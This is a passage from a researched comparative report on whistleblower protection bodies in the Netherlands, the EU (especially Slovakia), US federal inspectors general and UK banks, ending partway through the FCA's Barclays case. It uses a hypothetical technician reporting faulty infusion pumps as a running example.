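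The researchers concluded that there was little need to split the Authority. The four bodies said their arrangements worked well, and published evaluations of three of them contained nothing to contradict this. This reasonably supports separating people instead of organisations. But none of the four was a whistleblowing authority, and the researchers did not name them, so readers cannot judge how similar their work was. Ruys had reached much the same conclusion in 2017. He wanted to keep advisers out of decisions about investigations but thought a staff of about 20 should otherwise work together.

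The researchers also argued that the Authority's advisers no longer act on behalf of employees. The advisers give people information and initial guidance, and refer them elsewhere for legal help. This reduced the conflict between the two departments but left whistleblowers without an advocate. Since February 2024 the government has partly filled this gap by paying for a lawyer or mediator for people the Authority refers, whatever their income. The Authority made 38 such referrals in 2025.

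The name "House for Whistleblowers" still causes confusion. The evaluators thought it wrongly suggests that the organisation takes the whistleblower's side. The interior minister promised to look into a new name in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2020), the government's response to the evaluation, but the Authority has kept the old one.

### More requests, few whistleblowing cases

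On 18 February 2023, the Whistleblower Protection Act replaced the 2016 law and brought an EU directive into Dutch law. It made the Authority one of nine external bodies that can receive reports, alongside regulators such as the health inspectorate. It also shifted the burden of proof in court to the employer, as the Supreme Court confirmed in February 2025.

Many more people have approached the Authority since then.

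| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts of all kinds | 1,232 | 2,285 | 3,262 |
| New requests for advice | 369 | 467 | 697 |
| New requests for an investigation | 28 | 28 | 93 |
| Investigations completed | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These are the Authority's own figures. Dutch News' *Reports to whistleblowers' advice line up by 50% in a year* states that about 700 people asked for advice in 2024, but the correct year is 2025.

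The number of whistleblowing cases has hardly changed. Advisers classed 37 requests as suspected wrongdoing in 2023, according to the Huis voor Klokkenluiders' *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), and 41 in 2025. Only 26 of those 41 were among the 697 requests that arrived in 2025, and the other 15 dated from earlier years. Advisers may still class more of the 697 as suspected wrongdoing, because they had not finished with every request by the end of the year.

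The Authority could not keep up with the increase. It aims to contact people within five days, but by the end of summer 2025 they were waiting up to six weeks. The average wait had fallen to three weeks by December. At the end of the year, half of its investigation requests were still waiting for a decision. Lack of money is a more plausible explanation for these delays than for the failure of 2017, even though the budget has roughly doubled since then, to about €6 million.

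### The public-interest test

Critics think the law itself excludes too many people. It protects employees who report something other than a breach of EU law only if the public interest is at stake. The 2023 Act includes criteria meant to clarify this condition, such as whether the wrongdoing forms a pattern, is structural, or is serious or extensive. In *The State of the Whistleblower Protection Act in the Netherlands*, written for the Dutch branch of Transparency International, Rooijendijk (2026) objects that employees cannot know beforehand whether their report will qualify. Someone who reports a bullying manager, for example, may struggle to show that the problem goes beyond their own interests.

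Even judges disagree about the public-interest test. A nursing home dismissed an employee who had reported a suspected killing. A lower court accepted the dismissal because one death was not a pattern. In October 2024 an appeal court overturned the ruling because a suspected killing affects the public interest even if it happens once.

Judges also differ on what counts as a report. Some accept an email, while others expect the employee to have used the employer's formal procedure. The technician should therefore say plainly, in writing, that she is reporting a suspected danger.

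The research institute SEO and Leiden University studied how the Act was working in practice, and the government published their findings in March 2025. They found that employees, employers and authorities were generally positive about the Act but all struggled with its definition of wrongdoing. The trade union federation FNV wants to drop the public-interest requirement. Employers' organisations say this would make the law far too broad and create more uncertainty. In *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a progress report to parliament, the minister chose to explain the definition better and leave it unchanged until after an evaluation of the Act, which was due to start in late 2026.

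Dropping the test would probably help fewer people than one might expect from the low number of whistleblowing cases. Of the 686 advice requests the Authority closed in 2025, 28% came from people with no working relationship to the organisation, and advisers lost touch with the person in another 18%. Individual employment disputes, which the test is partly meant to exclude, made up 15%. But these figures leave out anyone who read the definition and decided not to call.

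### The missing power to impose sanctions

The Authority cannot punish an employer who breaks the Act. In 2020 the minister refused to let it give employers binding instructions or publish their names, arguing that such powers did not fit its role and that employees could go to court. Parliament disagreed and voted in 2022 to let the Authority impose sanctions on employers who retaliate, have no proper reporting procedure, or fail to tell staff about the procedure, but this power has never taken effect.

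The consultancy Pro Facto found legal faults in the sanctioning power parliament had passed. The text did not define the offences clearly enough or set a maximum fine. It penalised employers for ignoring the Authority's non-binding recommendations. It also made the investigation department responsible for imposing sanctions, which Pro Facto considered legally untenable. The minister concluded in July 2025 that no part of the power could take effect without a new law, and said that a bill was in preparation.

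The planned bill is narrower than what parliament voted for. The minister has put sanctions for retaliation on hold to see first how well free legal aid works. The bill would let the Authority act against employers who have no reporting procedure, do not tell staff about the one they have, or fail to protect a reporter's identity. A 2024 survey found that 10% of employers had no procedure and another 16% did not know whether they had one.

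The Authority regards sanctions for retaliation as essential. About nine in ten of the people it advises on whistleblowing cases say they have suffered some form of detriment. Employers' organisations answer that the Act already protects employees and that an employer should not be punished twice for the same conduct.

KWINK has since evaluated the legal aid. The minister reported in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) that users were positive about it and that it helped people who could not otherwise have afforded a lawyer. Hardly anyone had used the free mediation, so KWINK could not measure its effect. These results are encouraging, but they do not settle whether sanctions are needed, because a fine could also deter employers whose staff would never dare to sue, even with legal aid.

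Rooijendijk wrote in May 2026 that the government planned to submit the bill that year. In November the power to impose sanctions was still not in force, according to 1848.nl's *PwC rapportage taak-en budgetanalyse Huis voor klokkenluiders* (2026). That document is a letter in which the minister sent parliament a study by the consultancy PwC of what the Authority would need to supervise and punish employers. On the same day parliament received a new KWINK evaluation of the Authority covering 2020 to 2025, according to 1848.nl's *Zbo-evaluatie Huis voor Klokkenluiders* (2026).

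## National whistleblower authorities in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires each member state to name authorities outside the employer that can receive whistleblowers' reports, and to give them adequate resources. A state can do this by giving the work to regulators it already has, so EU law did not oblige the Netherlands to have a Whistleblowers Authority. The Directive mentions a single independent authority only as one possible way of supporting whistleblowers.

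Member states have chosen very different bodies to receive whistleblower reports. Germany uses its Federal Office of Justice, Finland its Chancellor of Justice and Hungary its human rights commissioner, according to *External reporting channels*, the truck maker Traton's list for people who want to report a problem outside the company.

### What an external channel must do

Suppose the technician reports the fast pumps to one of these authorities. Under the Directive, the authority has seven days to acknowledge her report, as an employer would, unless she asks it not to or the acknowledgement could reveal her identity. It must follow up diligently and give her feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The investigation may continue long after that, and the authority must also tell her the final outcome, under procedures set by national law. If it has no power over medical devices,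 it must pass her report securely to an authority that does and tell her without delay.

An employee can report to the national authority in writing or by telephone, or ask for a meeting. Only authorised staff may learn her name or anything that could reveal it. If an investigation or court case requires disclosure, the authority must normally warn her first and explain why in writing. It may use any trade secrets in her report only to follow up the report, which should reassure an employee whose best evidence is a confidential test result.

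The Directive also requires external channels to be "independent and autonomous", but it defines this narrowly. The authority must keep reports complete and confidential, prevent unauthorised staff from accessing them, and store them for later investigation. A government department with a separate, secure mailbox could probably meet these requirements, even if a minister appointed its head.

States must also give whistleblowers access to free, independent advice and to effective help from the authorities against retaliation. States must provide legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases, within the limits of other EU laws, and may offer financial and psychological support. Whistleblowers should also have access to interim relief (temporary protection during a court case), in a form set by national law.

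### Five national designs

The table compares five countries by what their main whistleblowing body could do for the technician.

| Country | Body | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| France | Defender of Rights | Directs her to the right authority and can certify that she qualifies as a whistleblower |
| Ireland | Protected Disclosures Commissioner | Passes her report to a suitable regulator and handles it only as a last resort |
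| Italy | ANAC, the anti-corruption authority | Receives her report and can fine an employer that retaliates |
| Slovakia | Whistleblower Protection Office | Refers her report to a competent authority and can suspend retaliation |
| Spain | Independent Whistleblower Protection Authority | Receives reports and protects whistleblowers as a newly created body |

The French model suits a country that spreads reports across many regulators. *External competent Authorities*, a list from the car parts maker Marelli, shows that France sends concerns about financial markets to the financial regulators, product safety to the consumer protection directorate, and aircraft to the civil aviation directorate. An employee could easily pick the wrong authority, so it helps that the Defender of Rights can direct her to the right one. Its certificate may also strengthen her position in a dispute with her employer,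 although a court can still disagree with it.

Ireland's commissioner makes sure that a report is still handled when no regulator will take it. However, this leaves the commissioner with the cases that no specialist regulator covers, so the most unfamiliar problems may go to the office with the least technical knowledge.

Italy's whistleblower authority, unlike the Dutch one, can fine employers, which gives them a reason to take its letters seriously. But it is an anti-corruption body, and a technician worried about infusion pumps might not think of contacting it.

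Spain's authority is new, so whistleblowing does not have to compete with older duties. But the authority had to hire staff, find offices and set up procedures before it could help anyone, and it did not start work until 2025, two years after parliament passed the law creating it.

### How Slovakia suspends a dismissal

Slovakia's office can act before a court rules. Suppose a Slovak hospital dismisses the technician after she reports the pumps. If she could only sue, she might go months without a salary before the court reached a judgment.

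Under the National Council of the Slovak Republic's *Act on the Protection of Whistleblowers of Anti-Social Activities* (2019), an employee dismissed after reporting a concern has 15 days from the day she learns of the dismissal to ask the Whistleblower Protection Office to suspend it. The office's *I'm facing retaliation* explains that she must state when and to whom she reported, when she learned of the dismissal, and why she thinks the two are connected. She also attaches her contract, the dismissal notice and a copy of her report. She can apply by signed letter, in person, or online with a qualified electronic signature. The office's website also has a simpler form for reporting retaliation, but she can't use it to request a suspension, and someone who confused the two could miss the deadline.

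The office then gives the hospital a reasonable period to prove that her report did not cause the dismissal. The hospital might succeed if it had announced, before she tested the pumps, that her department would close. The office would then have to give her its reasons for refusing to suspend the dismissal. If the hospital can't prove its case in time, the office must suspend the dismissal without delay, and it does not have to establish whether the pumps run fast.

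The suspension begins when the technician receives the office's confirmation and lasts 30 days. The office must tell her that she can ask a court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would protect her for longer. If she applies within the 30 days, the suspension continues until the court's decision takes effect. Otherwise, the dismissal can go ahead. The office can also take part in her court case.

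The main advantage of this power is that the technician stays employed during the first stage of the dispute, so the hospital gains nothing by prolonging it. The power is less useful against informal retaliation, because the office can suspend a transfer or a pay cut but cannot make colleagues speak to her.

Employees made only 15 requests for suspension in 2024, down from 26 the year before, according to Ivančík (2025), in *Protection of Whistleblowers in Practice*, a review for Transparency International's Slovak branch. Ivančík counts eight of the 15 as successful, while the office's English factsheet lists the same eight as dismissed. Either way, the office suspended at most about half of the measures. The figures do not show how many of these employees later won an injunction or kept their jobs.

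### Permission before retaliation

Slovak law has a stronger form of protection, which applies before the employer acts. A prosecutor or another competent authority can grant an employee the status of "protected whistleblower" if their report could help to clear up serious misconduct. The employer then needs the office's consent for almost any decision about the whistleblower's employment that the whistleblower has not agreed to. The office hears the employee's side and consents only if the employer shows that the decision has no causal connection to the report. Under the Act, a decision taken without consent is void.

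This status requires serious misconduct, meaning one of certain listed crimes, any crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, or an administrative offence that could bring a large fine, usually at least €30,000. The technician would qualify only if skipping the bench tests amounted to one of these. Protection normally ends three years after the proceedings end, or earlier if she leaves her job.

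Ivančík reports that the authorities granted 29 people protected whistleblower status in 2024. Employers asked the office ten times that year for consent to act against a protected whistleblower, and it consented twice. On average, one in five protected whistleblowers has an employer who plans to act against them, usually by dismissing them. This suggests that the consent requirement matters in practice, since employers could otherwise have gone ahead.

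The best-known test of the system involved investigators from a former police agency who had protected status. The interior minister suspended several of them without asking the office. The ministry argued that the whistleblower law did not take priority over the law on police service. The office disagreed and fined it €90,000, out of a maximum of €100,000. The ministry lost an appeal and paid the fine, then challenged it in court.

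Ivančík credits the office with withstanding heavy political pressure but considers the case a failure overall, because the investigators had been suspended anyway and a fine on a ministry only moves money within the state budget. Slovak law also allows fines of up to €6,000 on individuals who retaliate, and these would fall on the person responsible. In December 2025, the Constitutional Court provisionally suspended a law that would have replaced the office, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court provisionally suspends abolition of Whistleblower Protection Office* (2025).

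Demand for the office has grown quickly. The Whistleblower Protection Office's *Whistleblowing and Society 2025* (2026) shows that 554 people contacted the office in 2025, up from 404 in 2024, and that submissions rose from 180 to 335. The office imposed eight fines totalling €122,200. More people also reported retaliation, although a new form for such complaints may account for part of the rise. Meanwhile, prosecutors and other authorities granted protected status to far fewer people. The office cannot grant this status itself, so its strongest power depends on those authorities being willing to grant it.

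### Laws on paper and in practice

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024) examines how member states turned the Directive into national law. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden met the December 2021 deadline. About half of member states made mistakes with the duty to forward reports that reach the wrong authority. Several wrongly required employees to report internally first, or allowed them to go straight to an authority only in special circumstances. Some offered only general information on a website, although the Directive requires individual advice, and several did not properly provide for interim relief.

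The Commission compared legal texts and did not assess whether the authorities worked. It promised to evaluate the Directive's effects by the end of 2026. By April of that year, all 27 member states had a law, but none fully complied with the Directive, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Roundup of Updates April 2026* (2026). The Commission had taken states to court for passing their laws late but had not yet acted against any over the content of those laws.

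*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), a study of practice by Transparency International and two partner organisations, found that fragmented and under-resourced authorities struggled to prevent retaliation or impose meaningful sanctions. Whistleblowers had limited access to independent advice, which charities often provided without proper funding. Transparency International's *Whistleblowing Authorities in Europe* concludes that no country yet has institutions that perform all the necessary functions, from advice and protection to enforcement and data collection.

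There is less evidence about what works. The Directive has at least given every member state a legal framework and reporting channels to build on. NEIWA (2026), the national authorities' own network, reports positive feedback from the few countries that offer whistleblowers substantial support, including some that use fines to pay for financial help. Using fines this way is sensible, but the feedback does not show whether the support leads more people to speak up. NEIWA also admits that many states send the Commission incomplete figures that nobody can properly compare.

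The Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA) considers the delay between retaliation and a judge's first decision a major weakness. Many of its members cannot fine employers, and it is often unclear whether they can intervene in court on a whistleblower's behalf. One proposal from its members would require every state to let a court or authority suspend retaliation, much as Slovakia does. The president of the Slovak office was elected to lead NEIWA in 2025, so the network is not neutral about the Slovak model, but several other members described the same problem.

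NEIWA wants the EU to amend the Directive or issue firmer guidance, but Transparency International opposes reopening the Directive. In *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers*, it argues that the main faults lie in national laws and their enforcement, and that a revision could weaken existing protections. Slovakia's example supports part of this argument by showing that a state can let an office suspend a dismissal without waiting for the EU. But few governments seem eager to do so, which is the best reason for making it compulsory.

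### Visibility and expertise

A general office gives employees one place to start. The technician does not have to know whether fast pumps are a matter of product safety, public health or employment law before she calls. A general office is also easier to publicize than a dozen regulators with separate mailboxes.

Becoming well known takes time and money. In 2022 Slovakia's whistleblower office bought €400,000 of advertising on television, billboards and websites. Public awareness of the office rose from 12% to 23%, and monthly visits to its website grew from 776 to about 6,700. By 2024, 39% of Slovaks had heard of it. Ivančík finds this disappointing after so much publicity, including the dispute with the interior ministry.

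A general office usually lacks knowledge of the technician's subject, whereas a medical devices regulator can measure the pumps and may recognise the fault from another hospital. The Slovak office has to refer her report to an authority with the power to act on it. Its main contribution is to choose the right authority and withhold her name if she wants confidentiality. Each referral takes time, and the office may leave out a detail without realising that it matters. Specialist channels, such as the EU AI Office's reporting tool, avoid this step but are harder for employees to find.

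A general office's lack of expertise matters less in retaliation cases. To judge whether a dismissal was caused by a report, an office mostly needs to know about dates, contracts and how the employer treated other people. A general office handles many such cases, while a devices regulator may handle hardly any. It is therefore reasonable for a specialist regulator to deal with the danger and a general office to protect the employee, as is largely the case in Slovakia.

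However, the two questions are sometimes hard to separate. If the hospital claims that it dismissed the technician for taking measurements incompetently, the office has to judge whether that was the real reason. It would then need someone who can test a pump, and it has little time to find them.

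## Whistleblower coordinators and ombuds offices in the US government

Whistleblower protection coordinators in the US government mainly tell federal employees what rights they have and which office can enforce them. Unlike the Slovak office, they cannot suspend a dismissal. They work for inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies from within. An inspector general reports to the head of the agency, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 5* the head may not stop an audit or investigation.

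### From ombudsman to coordinator

Congress created the role of whistleblower coordinator in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which called its holder an "ombudsman". The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a non-profit watchdog, had called for such ombudsmen since 2009. Its *Watchdogs and Whistleblowers* (2014) cites a 2010 survey of federal employees in which only 55% agreed that their agency had taught them what their rights would be if they disclosed wrongdoing.

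The Senate committee behind the 2012 Act wanted the ombudsman to be an "intermediary" who would educate employees and could also recommend ways to settle a dispute before the employer retaliated, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Whistleblower Protection Coordination Act* (2017). But the Act gave the ombudsman only the task of educating employees. It also barred the ombudsman from acting as an employee's "legal representative, agent, or advocate", even though the word "ombudsman" comes from a Scandinavian word for a representative.

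Robert Storch held the role at the Department of Justice from 2012. He made a training video that the department required all its managers to watch, had posters put up in its offices, and helped design separate training for the FBI, whose employees have somewhat different protections. In his *Statement of Robert P. Storch* (2017) to a House subcommittee, he reported concerns that the title might lead employees to expect the services of a traditional ombudsman. He added that some of those services could conflict with an inspector general's duty to consider complaints independently.

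The programme expired in November 2017 because Congress had set a five-year limit. In June 2018 Congress revived it, made it permanent and renamed the ombudsman a "coordinator". Coordinators also gained direct access to the inspector general. They now also help the inspector general deal promptly with disclosures and complaints of retaliation, and help the bodies involved in a case communicate with each other.

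All 72 inspector general offices had an ombudsman by then, although the 2012 Act had required one only where the president appoints the inspector general. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the changes would cost less than $500,000 a year across the government, or under $7,000 per office, which would not pay for a new post in each. Storch, for example, was both ombudsman and deputy inspector general.

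### When an employee calls

Suppose the technician with the fast pumps works at a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. She could ask the coordinator how the inspector general handles reports and what protection she would have. Many coordinators keep these conversations confidential but cannot give legal advice, according to *Whistleblowers and Offices of Inspectors General*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. She should also ask whether the conversation counts as a report, because if it doesn't, it may not lead anyone to test the pumps.

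An employee would normally report through the inspector general's online form, hotline or email address. The inspector general does not have to investigate every report and may never tell the employee the result.

She could instead report the pumps to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency that enforces the main whistleblower protection law for federal employees. If OSC decides the pumps need investigating, it refers the matter to the department. The department may give the job to its inspector general, so the same investigators could examine the pumps whichever route she chose, but after an OSC referral the department must report its findings to an outside agency.

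The two routes also differ in how well they protect her name. An inspector general can reveal it without her consent if that is unavoidable during the investigation. OSC can do so only because of an imminent danger to public health or safety, or an imminent crime. A pump that overdoses patients might well count as an imminent danger, so OSC's stricter rule may help her less than it would help someone reporting a corrupt contract. A coordinator could explain this before she filed.

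If the hospital punished her, where she filed a complaint would depend on who employed her. As a civil servant, she would usually take a retaliation complaint to OSC. If she worked for a company that serviced the pumps under a federal contract, she would have to file with the inspector general to enforce her rights. Inspectors general can investigate retaliation but cannot order a remedy, as the advocacy group PEER's *Inspectors General* explains. The coordinator must also tell employees about the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal that hears federal employment cases.

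### Three offices with different jobs

Federal agencies also have ombuds who are separate from the coordinator. Some handle workplace problems and others handle complaints from the public, as *The Role of Ombudsmen in Dispute Resolution* noted in 2001. That report came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An employee could easily confuse the coordinator, OSC and a workplace ombuds, but they would do quite different things for the technician.

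| Office | What it can do for her | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection coordinator | Explains her rights and where to file | Cannot represent her or argue her case |
| Office of Special Counsel | Investigates retaliation and can require the department to report on the pumps | Refers the pumps back to the department for investigation |
| Agency ombuds for workplace issues | Discusses the problem in confidence and helps settle it informally | Makes no binding decisions |

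An employee who confuses a whistleblower coordinator with an ombuds could lose time or even a legal claim. As with other ombuds, telling a federal ombuds about a safety problem may not put the agency on notice. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *The Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (2016) recommends that agencies make this clear in everything they publish about an ombuds.

The Conference, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work, based this advice on a study it had commissioned, *A Reappraisal*. Houk, Rowe and colleagues (2016) reviewed the literature and gathered evidence on ombuds offices across the federal government through online surveys, interviews and programme documents. They also wrote case studies of promising practices and analysed the relevant law.

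The study found that different kinds of ombuds valued different parts of their work. Those serving employees were more likely to report giving people a safe way to discuss behaviour that seemed unsafe or illegal, while those serving the public were more likely to report improving their agency's policies or advocating for individuals. The whistleblower ombuds, who later became coordinators, described their achievements as giving specific information and guidance, so they were already running an information service even though their title suggested a different role.

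The Conference concluded that ombuds could warn agencies of problems early and save them money on litigation. Much of the evidence for this came from ombuds describing their own work, so it is more reliable about what they do than about how effective they are. The Conference recommended that every office arrange regular evaluations.

The Conference also advised any office that uses the ombuds title without meeting the profession's core standards to consider changing its name. Congress renamed the whistleblower ombudsmen about eighteen months later.

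### An ombuds for congressional staff

The House of Representatives still uses the word "ombuds" for an office that does not receive or investigate whistleblowers' disclosures. Its Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds trains and advises the staff of members and committees, and gives anyone who contacts it with a concern a list of places that might help.

The work is useful because many whistleblowers write to Congress. If the technician emailed her representative about the pumps, a new caseworker trying to help might forward the email to the hospital with the technician's name still on it. The Office teaches staff how to avoid such mistakes and advises them on individual cases, but they remain responsible for each case.

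The Office had four full-time employees in 2025 and spent about $908,000. Devine, Jones and colleagues report in *2025 Annual Report* that 592 staff from 276 congressional offices took at least one of the Office's courses. The Office also gave 258 consultations on individual cases, about five a week, and helped introduce three ways for congressional staff to exchange encrypted messages with whistleblowers.

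In a year-end survey, 89% of the congressional staff who responded said they were very satisfied with the Office, but the survey does not show whether whistleblowers fared any better. Use of the case service may be more informative. Only 28% of congressional offices asked for help with a case, though some of the others may not have had a difficult one.

### What information can achieve

Coordinators can be valuable even though they only provide information, because the American system is hard to navigate. The technician would need to know whether she counted as a civil servant or a contractor, which office could act on her complaint, and who might reveal her name. A coordinator might answer these questions in one conversation and save her from spending months with the wrong office.

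There is little evidence of how well coordinators do this. The closest thing to an audit is POGO's 2014 review of the websites of 72 inspectors general, which found that most of those required to appoint an ombudsman had posted clear information about the role. Government Executive (2014) reported that POGO faulted the inspectors general at Homeland Security, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the Railroad Retirement Board for publishing "little to no information". POGO praised those at Agriculture, Labor and Justice. The review shows at which agencies employees could have found the ombudsman, but it doesn't measure the quality of the ombudsman's advice.

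Others praised the programme when Congress was deciding whether to renew it. The Government Accountability Project called it "an unqualified success". OSC said that inspectors general now shared more information with each other and with OSC. Neither statement shows that more employees knew their rights or that fewer suffered retaliation. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Whistleblower Protection Extension Act of 2017* (2018) calls the programme successful but states that too many federal employees remained unaware of their legal protection.

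PEER calls the role "merely advisory". This is a little harsh, since PEER relies on the wording of the 2012 Act and leaves out the duties Congress added in 2018. A coordinator can now ask the inspector general's staff why a case is late. English guardians can put the same question to the managers responsible for the danger, a role the law does not give American coordinators. If the hospital ignored the technician, her coordinator could tell her where to complain but would have no duty to keep asking about the pumps.

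Better information can also bring in more complaints than investigators can handle. Storch predicted that retaliation cases would increase as more employees learned their rights, and warned that inspectors general were already short of staff. Later in 2017, the GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* found that the Defense Department's inspector general had missed timeliness goals in more than 83% of retaliation cases brought by civilian and contractor employees.

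The new title is more accurate, but it can still create false expectations. An employee could reasonably think that a "whistleblower protection coordinator" protects whistleblowers. The *Whistleblower Protection Coordinator* page from the Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General gives an email address, then sensibly warns employees that the coordinator can explain their options but cannot represent or advocate for them.

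### The dismissals since 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. By March 2026 the total had reached 21, according to *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a critical report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. A president can legally remove an inspector general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. The January emails mentioned only "changing priorities", and the dismissals took effect immediately. Storch, by then inspector general at the Defense Department, was one of eight who sued. Pasternak writes that many or most of the dismissals have been found illegal. Following the rules would have delayed the dismissals but might not have prevented them.

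Some inspectors general were dismissed soon after criticizing the administration. The inspector general at USAID was dismissed a day after his office warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had weakened its oversight of humanitarian aid. The acting inspector general at the Department of Education was dismissed less than two weeks after she told Congress that the department was obstructing her work. The timing doesn't prove that they were dismissed for their criticism, but other inspectors general will have noticed it.

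These changes matter to coordinators because coordinators work for the inspector general. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that the president replaced the dismissed inspector general at Veterans Affairs with Cheryl Mason, who had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. The technician's coordinator would still have direct access to the inspector general, but the technician might hesitate to report a hospital to someone who had recently advised the head of the department that runs it. *Project 2025 contributor nominated for government watchdog position* (Newhouse, 2026) says that the president's nominee for inspector general at the Interior Department was reportedly already working in that office as a political appointee.

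Inspectors general also have fewer people to investigate what employees report. The average office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to a Partnership for Public Service study cited by Newhouse (2026) in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. Katz and Alms found that these offices issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than they averaged in the same months of 2020 to 2024.

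Some investigators have also lost access to evidence. In March 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that the department had denied or revoked his office's access to at least eight databases. A coordinator there could send an employee to the right investigators, who might then be unable to see the records they needed.

The administration also tried to close the council through which inspectors general coordinate their work. It put a hold on the council's funding in 2025, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). The council hosts the coordinators' working group, and Congress gave it the job of developing best practices for the coordinators. One of its committees reviews complaints against inspectors general, so an employee who thought an inspector general was burying a report might need the council too.

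The president also dismissed the head of OSC, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. A court reinstated him for a few weeks, but an appeals court allowed the dismissal to take effect while the case continued, and he dropped his challenge in March. When employees suffer retaliation, coordinators direct many of them to OSC. An employee who distrusts a new inspector general now has less reason to see OSC as an independent alternative.

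Some employees have also lost faith in the Merit Systems Protection Board. Liz Oyer, whom the Justice Department dismissed as pardon attorney in 2025, called the board "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement, according to *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement* (Wagner, 2026). She is one person in a dispute, so her view is weak evidence of how the board treats others. Coordinators still have to tell employees about the board, whether or not those employees trust it.

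The rules that coordinators explain may change too. The administration is considering much wider use of non-disclosure agreements for federal employees. Democrats from Virginia have responded with a bill that would let whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking such an agreement (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). If agencies adopt these agreements, employees will need to know what they can still report, and the coordinator would be an obvious person to ask.

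In October 2025, lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's actions would discourage whistleblowing (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*). This is plausible, but the figures on audits and investigations cannot confirm it because they do not show how many employees approached a coordinator or decided not to. Coordinators have the same legal duties as before and can still accurately advise employees where to take a concern, but the offices they recommend have become weaker.

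## Whistleblowers' champions at UK banks and the Barclays case

A whistleblowers' champion at a UK bank usually sits on the board, and so has more authority than an English guardian or an American coordinator. But the champion may never speak to anyone who has reported a concern. A risk analyst who thinks her bank is hiding losses on its loans, for example, would report this to the bank's whistleblowing team, whose work the champion oversees.

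### Why one person answers for the system

The idea came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013), a report on the failings of British banks before and after the financial crisis. The Commission was shocked by how many bank staff had ignored misbehaviour. It thought that banks had divided responsibility among so many people that anyone could disown it, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to a named senior person, who would formally accept it, so that regulators would know whom to act against.

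One of these responsibilities was whistleblowing, which the Commission wanted to give to a non-executive director, preferably the chairman. A director who may have to answer personally for a bad whistleblowing system has a good reason to ask about it at board meetings, whereas directors who share the responsibility can each assume that another is asking.

The Commission also wanted this director to protect individual whistleblowers. The director might, for example, have to approve any change to the analyst's pay or role, much as a board of senior managers reviewed dismissals at the Millstone nuclear plant. If the analyst later complained of retaliation, the director would have to satisfy the regulator that the bank had treated her properly.

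The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) consulted on a version of this plan in February 2015. Of the 44 responses about the champion, 28 were in favour and five were opposed. Some opponents argued that naming one director would make other senior managers pay less attention, the reverse of the Commission's theory. Others thought a champion would be too remote to reassure anyone. Many respondents also objected to giving practical tasks to a non-executive director. The FCA's *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* (2015) explains the final rules, which kept the champion but removed most of the practical work.

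| Task | Earlier proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with whistleblowers | Champion is open to direct approaches (FCA) | Champion need not handle disclosures |
| Retaliation | Champion answers personally for protecting whistleblowers (Commission) | Champion oversees the policies meant to protect them |
| Monitoring after a report | Firm tracks whistleblowers for signs of mistreatment (FCA) | No specific duty to track them |
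| Annual report to the board | Champion prepares it (FCA) | Champion oversees its preparation |

The champion should have enough authority, independence, information and resources to do the job, including access to independent legal advice. The FCA also requires the system that the champion oversees to take concerns from anyone, including people who do not give their names. The bank must keep records, give feedback where feasible, and report to its board at least once a year on how well its arrangements work. It must also tell the FCA if it loses an employment tribunal case over retaliation against a whistleblower.

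These rules apply to insurers and to all but the smallest banks, building societies and credit unions. Firms had to appoint champions by 7 March 2016 and meet the other requirements by 7 September. The letters at issue in the Barclays case arrived between those dates.

### Two letters and two searches

Barclays says it appointed Mike Ashley, a non-executive director, as its whistleblowers' champion in March 2016. An investigations and whistleblowing team in the compliance department handled the reports. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) describes what happened next.

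On 21 June 2016 a board member received a letter signed "John Q. Public", whose author claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. It made personal allegations about a senior employee whom the chief executive, Jes Staley, had brought to the bank. It also questioned the hiring process and Staley's handling of the issues at a previous employer. The compliance department received the letter the same day and treated it as whistleblowing. By 23 June Staley also had a copy, which he emailed to a friend outside the bank who knew the employee.

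A second letter with similar allegations reached the bank's New York office on 24 June. The writers said they worked for Barclays. Staley recognised that the bank's whistleblowing policy might protect them, so he did not try to identify them. But he thought the first letter fell outside the policy, which covered only employees. He suspected that someone at his former employer had written the first letter out of malice, and he worried that it would make it harder to recruit senior people. On 28 June he asked the bank's security team to identify its author.

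The next day the heads of compliance, legal affairs and human resources advised Staley to stop. They warned that both letters might count as whistleblowing, in which case he should not get involved. He was frustrated but accepted the advice, and the whistleblowing team told the security team not to trace the author.

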